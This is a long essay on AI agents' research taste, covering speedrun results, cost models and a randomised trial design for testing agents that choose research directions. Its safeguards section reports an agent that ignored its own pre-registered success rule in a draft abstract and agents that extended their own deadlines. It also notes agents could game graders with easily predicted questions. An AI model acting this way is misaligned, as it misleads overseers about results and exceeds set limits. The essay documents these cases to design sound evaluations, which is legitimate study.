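METR's report on RE-Bench offers some support for Anthropic's suggestion that many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of taste. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to 0, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very successful approach, which is enough if only the best attempt counts.

Whether this works depends on how many ideas there are, what a test costs and how many of the ideas are good. Suppose the hospital group has $10,000, and each idea has the same independent chance *p* of being good. If the group tests *n* ideas and every test is accurate, the chance of finding at least one good idea is

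1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With invented numbers:

| Situation | Ideas available | Cost of a test | Share of good ideas | Ideas tested | Chance of finding a good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training runs | 1,000 | $10 | 1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| Each test needs radiologists | 1,000 | $1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| Good ideas are very rare | 1,000 | $10 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 10% |
| The agent keeps repeating itself | 20 | $10 | 1% | 20 | 18% |
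| Radiologists test an expert's shortlist | 10 | $1,000 | 20% | 10 | 89% |

When each test is a short training run, taste adds almost nothing because the group can afford to test every idea. When each test needs radiologists, a shortlist raises the chance of success from 10% to 89%. If the agent has only 20 distinct ideas, testing them all costs $200, and the remaining $9,800 of the budget can't raise the chance of success.

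Real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the short training runs pass 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Of the 1,000 ideas, about 8 good and 50 bad ones would pass. Rerunning those 58 would remove most of the bad ones if they had passed by luck. But an idea that only trained the model to match the second hospital's labelling habits would pass every time.

In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program over two days, testing each for about five minutes. It kept about 20, which together made training about 11% more efficient.

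METR (2026) tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 and use 32 graphics processors. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants and made training about 1% faster, while Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR measured their programs again.

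Many of GPT-5.5's 650 variants were permutations of the same few settings, so they contained far fewer than 650 ideas. METR also interviewed two people who together held 25 of the competition's records. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records.

The experiments in *rTaste* are closer to the favourable case. Each cost a few dollars to propose and run, and the auditors and novelty judges found 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices weren't measurably better than the experiments they happened to write down first, but this hardly mattered because *rTaste* could run them all at that price. Only 73 of the 194 were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. Spread over those 73, the cost of all 415 experiments comes to about $22 each, excluding the cost of judging the results.

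But these were small experiments, meant to show whether a larger study would be worthwhile, and a bad choice gets expensive in the larger study. Nobody can try 1,000 changes to the training of a frontier model, because finding out whether one works may take millions of dollars of computing, according to METR.

### Incremental progress and falling returns

Setting direction may matter less than people suppose. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude now does well. The speedrun fits this description. Since January 2025, its contributors have cut the training time by 57% through many small improvements, none larger than 8%.

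Even small improvements take work to find, though. The two record-holders METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tinkered for roughly 20 hours before seeing any sign that a particular idea would work.

Agents may also run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The share of possible improvements still left is

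λe^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*h*)

where λ is the share that an agent can reach, *a* is the agent's effort and *h* is human effort, each scaled by how fast it finds improvements. People can reach the whole tree, so their effort appears in both terms.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements, nobody else is working, and for every $1,000 spent the agents find half of what remains within their reach. They find 20% of all the improvements with the first $1,000, 10% with the second and 5% with the third. The other 60% will remain regardless of spending. Running the same agent twice therefore doesn't double the progress. A better model that can reach 60% of all the improvements would produce another burst of progress, and then its returns would fall too.

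METR's speedrun results roughly match this pattern. Most agents that made real progress did so early and then slowed down. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. On that estimate, Opus 4.8 was as cost-effective as people up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. At larger budgets, people would have made more progress. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments. The starting program also already included some improvements by AI, which left less for the agents to find.

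The apple-picking model defines the top of the tree as whatever agents can't find, without explaining why they can't find it. It therefore doesn't establish Iyer's conclusion, in *Does AI speed up research?* (2026), that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. An agent might fail to reach an improvement because it never thinks of it, can't implement it or lacks the resources to test it, and only the first of these is clearly a lack of taste.

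The model also leaves out the possibility that a human discovery gives agents new improvements to find. In October 2024, contributors to the speedrun invented Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights that cut training time by 21%. Developers later used it to train much larger models. A method like this probably gives agents many new settings to tune. If so, agents' returns would fall more slowly, but their progress would depend on people continuing to supply new methods.

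Journalist Timothy Lee offers a possible explanation for the limit in *I don't think we are close to “AI scientists”*. He argues that scientists form hunches as they work because their brains keep learning patterns they can't fully put into words. A language model learns this way only during training, after which its weights stay fixed.

Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay of his, and it identified him as the author but couldn't explain how. It could do this because its training data included plenty of his writing. An agent running experiments has to rely on its limited working memory and on notes to itself, which can't record hunches that nobody can put into words. Lee compares the agent's situation to an office that hires a different temporary worker each week, who can learn about the job only from the previous worker's notes.

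One result in *rTaste* fits Lee's argument. After reading a paper, exploring its code and searching the literature, agents predicted the results of their own experiments. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments, predicted the results about as well. The agents seem to have gained no useful hunches from their extra work beyond what they had written down. But they made their predictions before running anything, so this doesn't directly test learning from experiments.

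*TasteVal* comes closer to one, and its results fit Lee's view less well. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the first 30 hours of computing in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Models can evidently carry over enough from one experiment to the next, through notes and working memory, to help on tasks of that length.

Developers can also train a model on past experience. Pan and colleagues trained one on the reasoning of a teacher that had seen which direction turned out better, and it then made better decisions on unfamiliar tasks. Lee's objection is therefore strongest for a single long project, where the agent would need the hunch before its developers next trained it.

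### Faster research with people in charge

People in this debate often confuse the claim that agents can set a research direction with the claim that research can speed up while people continue to set it. Execution scores are much more direct evidence about the second claim, because an agent that only runs experiments still lets a researcher test more of her own ideas.

Anthropic treats execution and research taste as separate abilities. It argues that its progress would continue to accelerate even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each researcher would be steering far more work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *rTaste* cites a METR assessment from around the same time, which found no evidence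 that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas.

How far this can go depends on how much of the work is direction-setting. If people spend a share *s* of their time on it and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If its share is 5% and the rest becomes ten times faster, research becomes about 6.9 times faster. If its share is 40%, research becomes only about 2.2 times faster, and no more than 2.5 times faster even if execution is instant. Iyer can therefore accept that AI speeds up analysis and writing and still doubt that research as a whole will speed up much.

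The share of research time spent working out what to try probably varies a lot between fields, and people may not record it well. One record-holder interviewed by METR estimated that he spent about 500 hours in a year thinking and chatting about ideas, separately from the work on his 18 records. He and another contributor averaged about 24 hours on each record they discussed in detail, and at that rate his 18 would have taken 432 hours. By this rough count, he spent more than half his time working out what to try.

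## How to test whether an agent can usefully steer open-ended research

An agent steers research usefully if the directions it chooses yield more valuable results than an alternative would with the same resources. Any claim that an agent is useful has to name that alternative. For example, an agent that chooses research directions better than chance but worse than an experienced radiologist could help a hospital that has nobody to ask, but would do harm in one where it overruled the radiologist.

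The cost of research includes the cost of choosing what to investigate. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025), a set of scientific tasks for agents, records what each agent spends, because even asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking a majority vote can raise its score. Suppose a radiologist charges $2,000 to pick a project and an agent charges $20. If each gets $10,000 for experiments, the test compares only the quality of their choices. If each gets $12,000 for both choosing and experiments, the agent has $1,980 more for experiments and might win with slightly worse choices. The definition calls for the second comparison, but the testers should report how each side split its money, so that readers can see whether the agent chose better or just more cheaply.

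### A field and a budget

The test should give the agent a field and a budget and let it choose the question. For the hospital project, the agent might be told to improve how two hospitals use imaging models and given $12,000 and three months. The instructions wouldn't mention that the model misses more pneumonia cases at the second hospital. The agent would have to notice this, or find something better to study. It would also need the means to act on what it noticed, such as permission to have radiologists relabel images.

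The wording of the field description can affect what an agent chooses to study. Fujimura found that new instructions changed an agent's topic from workflow caches to drinking water. Even with fixed instructions, four of Fujimura's five final studies used the same kind of satellite data, although no run had access to another. The procedure had asked for a recent technology with public outputs and public answers to check them against, which probably left few options. A good test would therefore use many fields, have people with no stake in the result describe them, and give the experts exactly the same text as the agent.

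### Four ways to choose

The testers assign projects at random to four groups, or arms, which differ only in how someone or something chooses the direction:

| Arm | Who writes the possible directions | Who picks one |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses | Expert | The same expert |
| Agent chooses | Agent | Agent |
| Agent proposes, expert chooses | Agent | Expert |
| Cheap rule | Agent | A random draw, or a rule such as "take the first one written" |

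The difference in results between letting the agent choose a direction and using a simple rule shows whether the agent can judge its own ideas. If experts pick better directions from the agent's list than the agent does, the list contains good ideas that the agent overlooks. If the experts' own directions do better still, the list is missing better ideas.

Here are three possible sets of results, with invented success rates:

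| What the agent is like | Expert chooses | Agent chooses | Agent proposes, expert chooses | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas, poor judgement | 50% | 30% | 48% | 28% |
| Poor ideas | 50% | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| Good ideas, good judgement | 50% | 49% | 50% | 28% |

Without the third arm, the first two agents would look identical. But a hospital should treat them differently. It could let the first agent write the list and pay a radiologist for an hour to choose from it. With the second agent, that hour would be mostly wasted, so the radiologist should come up with the project herself.

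The third arm only works if the expert can't rewrite the proposals, because otherwise a good result might come from her own ideas. Chan and colleagues, who propose randomised comparisons of AI systems, people and mixed teams, also note that what a mixed team's success means depends on how its members interact. The expert should still be able to reject the whole list, and the testers should count how often she does.

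A simple rule, such as picking the experiment written first, can be hard to beat. In *rTaste*, AI auditors valued an agent's top choice among its five experiments most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But its lead over the experiment written first was only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Comparing the agent's ranking only with a random pick would have overstated how good it was.

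A random draw from the agent's own list can't show whether the list is any good. A fifth arm could test this with the direction swap described earlier, which draws from a list written by other people.

The choice of experts also affects the result. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Their baseline was the best of several attempts, which is a higher standard than a typical researcher's work, so researchers should state which of these standards their test uses.

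### The same executor in every arm

The executor is whoever carries out the chosen project. If experts and agents each ran their own experiments, the test would measure coding ability as well as the choice of project. Jaffe and Sherburn use a fixed coding agent as the executor, don't tell it whether its instructions come from a person or a model, and have two other models monitor the messages in each direction.

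If a test uses several executors, every arm needs the same mix of them. *rTaste* used two, and the auditors judged 18% of one executor's experiments unsound, compared with 3% of the other's. If an arm happened to get the weaker executor more often, its choices of what to investigate would look worse than they were.

Steering continues after the first choice, so the executor should return results at fixed points and let whoever made that choice decide whether to continue. If the executor decided instead, the test would cover only the first choice. In the third arm, the agent would propose the next steps and the expert would pick one.

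### What counts as a valuable result

Blind expert grading gives an answer within weeks. The testers would put all the papers in one style and hide which arm each came from, as in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. Several graders should read each paper, because about half of the variation in scores was subjective when NeurIPS repeated its reviews, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*.

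Graders also need to judge a failed prediction by how much they learned from it. In *rTaste*, half of the sound experiments that didn't produce the predicted result still gave informative evidence, but the auditors tended to rank experiments higher when the prediction had come true. An agent could exploit this by choosing questions whose answers are easy to predict.

The agent also should not decide what counts as success. Four sets of *rTaste* proposals tested whether a language model's own mistakes harm its output more than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported the idea, but three experiments had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 points and failed. Judging agents by their own thresholds would have penalised the one that set a higher standard.

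Replication by another team catches false claims that a grader who reads only the paper could miss, but a finding can replicate and still be useless. Whether others use a finding is closer to what people mean by its value. In the hospital project, use might mean that the second hospital changes how it labels borderline images. Use also depends on publicity, so the testers would have to release the results of every arm in the same way, then wait a year or more to see whether anyone uses them.

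One reasonable main measure is the share of projects that blind graders call useful and that another team can replicate. The testers should choose the main measure before the projects start, because with four measures and four arms, some comparison will probably favour the agent by chance.

### Rare successes and slow ones

In a success rate, a modest success counts as much as a huge one. Suppose 92 of the experts' 93 projects are worth 1 unit each and the other is worth 1,000, while each of the agent's 93 projects is worth 2. The experts' average is about 11.7, nearly six times the agent's, although the agent did better on almost every project.

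An average is very unreliable here. If each project has a 1% chance of being a huge success, an arm of 93 projects has a 39% chance of containing none. An arm would need 299 projects to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A test of practical size can therefore show who produces more useful results, but not who is more likely to make a rare breakthrough. Testers should publish the value of every project so that readers can see how much the average depends on one or two.

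Some important work also looks unimportant for years. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the LSTM, a neural network design for processing sequences such as speech. It appeared in 1997, gathered citations slowly for a decade while the field favoured other methods, and later powered voice assistants. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis that didn't mention neural networks. Researchers popularised backpropagation for machine learning in 1986. Blind graders would probably have scored the thesis low on usefulness to AI after three months, and after three years.

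These examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they don't show how often neglected work turns out to matter, and most obscure theses presumably stay obscure. Still, they are a reason to grade the same projects again after, say, one, three and ten years. The agent will be out of date by the last grading, but the later grades would still show which early measures had predicted lasting value.

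Lotfi and colleagues also recommend selecting partly at random among submissions of similar quality, because reviewers who take the same shortcuts make the same mistakes. If they are right, the random arm might get better grades after ten years than it did at first.

### Testing a model on the past

A backtest avoids the wait for results. Testers take a model whose training data ends at some past date, give it only the literature up to that date, and ask it to choose research directions. They then check its choices against what happened afterwards. For example, a model trained on text up to 2020 could choose directions for 2021, and the testers would already have more than five years of results.

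The main danger is contamination, because a model trained on later research can recall it instead of predicting it. *HindSight* set its cutoff at June 2023 but used a model whose training data ran to December 2023, so the model may have read some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. The paper wrongly calls this six-month gap a safety margin. Its main comparison is probably less affected, because both systems used the same model. The system that could look up earlier papers scored 0.297, and the one that couldn't scored 0.119.

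*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes more precautions. Its 500 tasks come with a fixed library of papers from before the cutoff, and the agents have no web access. It also checks the answers of proprietary models for explicit mentions of later work. This check can't catch a model that favours a direction because it remembers the outcome but doesn't mention it. The surest protection is to test a model trained only on text from before the cutoff.

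That protection limits the length of the backtest. Current models are trained on recent data, so a clean test of them can cover only months. Most *ForeSci* tasks have outcome windows of three or six months, which is long enough to see what is becoming popular but rarely what was worth doing. A ten-year window would need either a very old model, which would be weak, or a new one trained only on old text.

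The historical record also has no outcomes for directions that nobody pursued. An agent might have proposed in 2023 that someone compare how two hospitals label images. If nobody did so, we can't tell from the record whether it was a good idea. *HindSight* gives such ideas a score of zero, and 58% of the ideas from the system without literature search scored zero. Presumably some of these were bad ideas and others had just not been tried.

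The testers could fill part of this gap by carrying out a random sample of the unpursued directions. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 directions match nothing in the later literature. If the testers try 10 of those 40 and two give useful results, they can estimate that about eight of the 40 would. An estimate from ten projects is very rough, but it is better than assuming that none of the 40 would give useful results.

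In *ForeSci*, the agent often chooses from a fixed set of directions already visible in the earlier literature. This makes the questions fairer, but the agent doesn't have to think of a direction that others had missed. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) rewards conformity more. It uses 152 papers and scores agents on how closely their ideas, experiment designs and papers resemble those of the human researchers. An agent that chose a better direction than the humans would lose points. Backtests are an easy way to reject agents that choose badly, but they are much less suited to showing that an agent chooses better than people do.

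### How many projects the test needs

Suppose experts' directions succeed 50% of the time and the agent's 30%. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The number of projects needed in each arm is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

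where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, here 0.4. The first term in the brackets is about 1.358 and the second about 0.570, so n is 1.928² / 0.04, or about 93.

Four arms would need 372 projects. At the 103.4 hours per idea in the data that Wen and colleagues used, these would take researchers about 38,500 hours, or 19 years of full-time work. Agents could carry out the projects instead for about $1.1 million, based on the $3,000 in model credits that each agent received in the shadow evaluations, plus the cost of computing and graders. Grading may be the harder part. Each review in those evaluations took an expert days, which is partly why they covered only two papers.

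Detecting smaller differences takes far more projects, about 356 per arm to tell 30% from 40%. With only 20 projects per arm, a test would detect the difference between 30% and 50% about a quarter of the time, so it would usually miss an effect large enough to matter.

### Cheaper designs

Pairing, which means running both arms in every field with the same materials and budget, can reduce the number of projects because an easy field helps both arms equally. Suppose only the expert's project succeeds in 25% of fields, only the agent's succeeds in 5%, and both succeed or both fail in the rest. The success rates can still be 50% and 30%, but about 57 fields are enough, or 114 projects instead of 186. This saving depends on the two results tending to agree. If they were unrelated, the testers would need about 96 fields, or 192 projects, and pairing would save nothing.

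Another way to save money is to run every direction on the agent's list. If there are five, the same five results can be used to score the agent's choice, an expert's choice from that list, and the average random draw. Only directions that the experts propose themselves need separate projects. *rTaste* ran whole lists for about $15 each when a single agent wrote the proposals, so 93 lists would cost roughly $1,400. But each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and good choices at that scale may not carry over to projects that take months.

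The *rTaste* agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so their rankings had no consequences. The paper suggests a follow-up in which an agent divides a fixed budget among its own experiments and can revise the split after the first results, while human researchers do the same with an equal budget. This would be close to the first two arms of the full test.

A third option is to test only the decision to stop or restart, which the agents in the shadow evaluations handled badly. At fixed points, perhaps a third and two thirds of the way through a project, the testers make two copies of it. One copy continues and the other takes a new direction, each with the remaining budget. Before either runs, the agent and an expert read the same records and predict which will do better. In the hospital project, they might have to decide after a week of adjusting contrast whether to switch to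 working on the labels.

Testers must fix in advance the points at which the agent decides whether to continue or give up, rather than pick moments when someone had gone wrong, as Anthropic's test of next steps did. They must also compare the agent with a simple rule, such as always continuing, because if continuing is the better option 90% of the time, an agent that never gives up will be right 90% of the time. Even an agent that made these decisions perfectly might be poor at choosing what to study in the first place.

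### Safeguards

Some precautions apply to all of these designs:

- Register directions beforehand. The agent and the experts record what they will study, why, and what result would change their minds. In one of Fujimura's runs, an agent wrote a rule for judging its main result and then ignored it in the abstract of its draft. An AI reviewer with access to the records caught this, and the final paper said that the effect had not been established.
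- Report every attempt, including pilots and crashes. Fujimura registered five runs but later counted the pilot as one of them and dropped the last, after seeing three of the results. Because the paper discloses this, readers can decide how much it matters.
- Log human help. Fujimura's logs contain 14 messages that restarted stalled sessions, five that passed on reviews and none that gave research advice. Someone other than the agent should keep the log. In three runs, the agent misread a restart message and extended its own deadline, though only by up to 260 seconds.
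- Use independent graders. They shouldn't work for the agent's developer or have proposed any of the directions. AI graders can't yet replace them. Two AI reviewers gave Fujimura's five papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, and no human graded them.
- Decide how to count refusals. Two of the models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested refused one of the eight tasks, which the benchmark treats as missing data. That is reasonable for comparing skill, but a research group whose agent refuses to work in its field gets nothing from it.

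### Results for and against the agent

The test, like the direction swap, provides little information about the agent unless the experts beat the random draw. Here a tie could also mean that the graders could not recognise good work.

If the experts did win, the best evidence for the agent would be that its choices beat both the random draw and the first-written rule at the same total cost. The advantage should hold up when the test is repeated and appear in fields that the developers hadn't used to tune the agent. This would justify using the agent where the alternative is a cheap rule.

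Showing that the agent can replace an expert requires a larger trial. With 93 projects per arm and success rates of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 points either way, so the agent could be considerably worse even if the trial found no difference. The testers should decide in advance how large a drop in success rate they would accept. To rule out a drop of more than 10 points, they would need about 390 projects per arm, assuming that the agent is really as good as the experts.

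If a large enough test found the agent's choices no better than random draws from its own list, that would count against the agent. If experts chose much better from the same list, the agent could still be a useful source of ideas, but it shouldn't decide which ones to fund. An advantage in the first grades that vanished on replication would suggest that the agent had learned to choose projects that look good on paper.

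The result may also differ between fields. An agent might beat the experts when a program can score each attempt within minutes, but lose to them when each test takes two radiologists a week. A research group could then let the agent choose training data while people still decided whether the missed pneumonia cases were worth studying.
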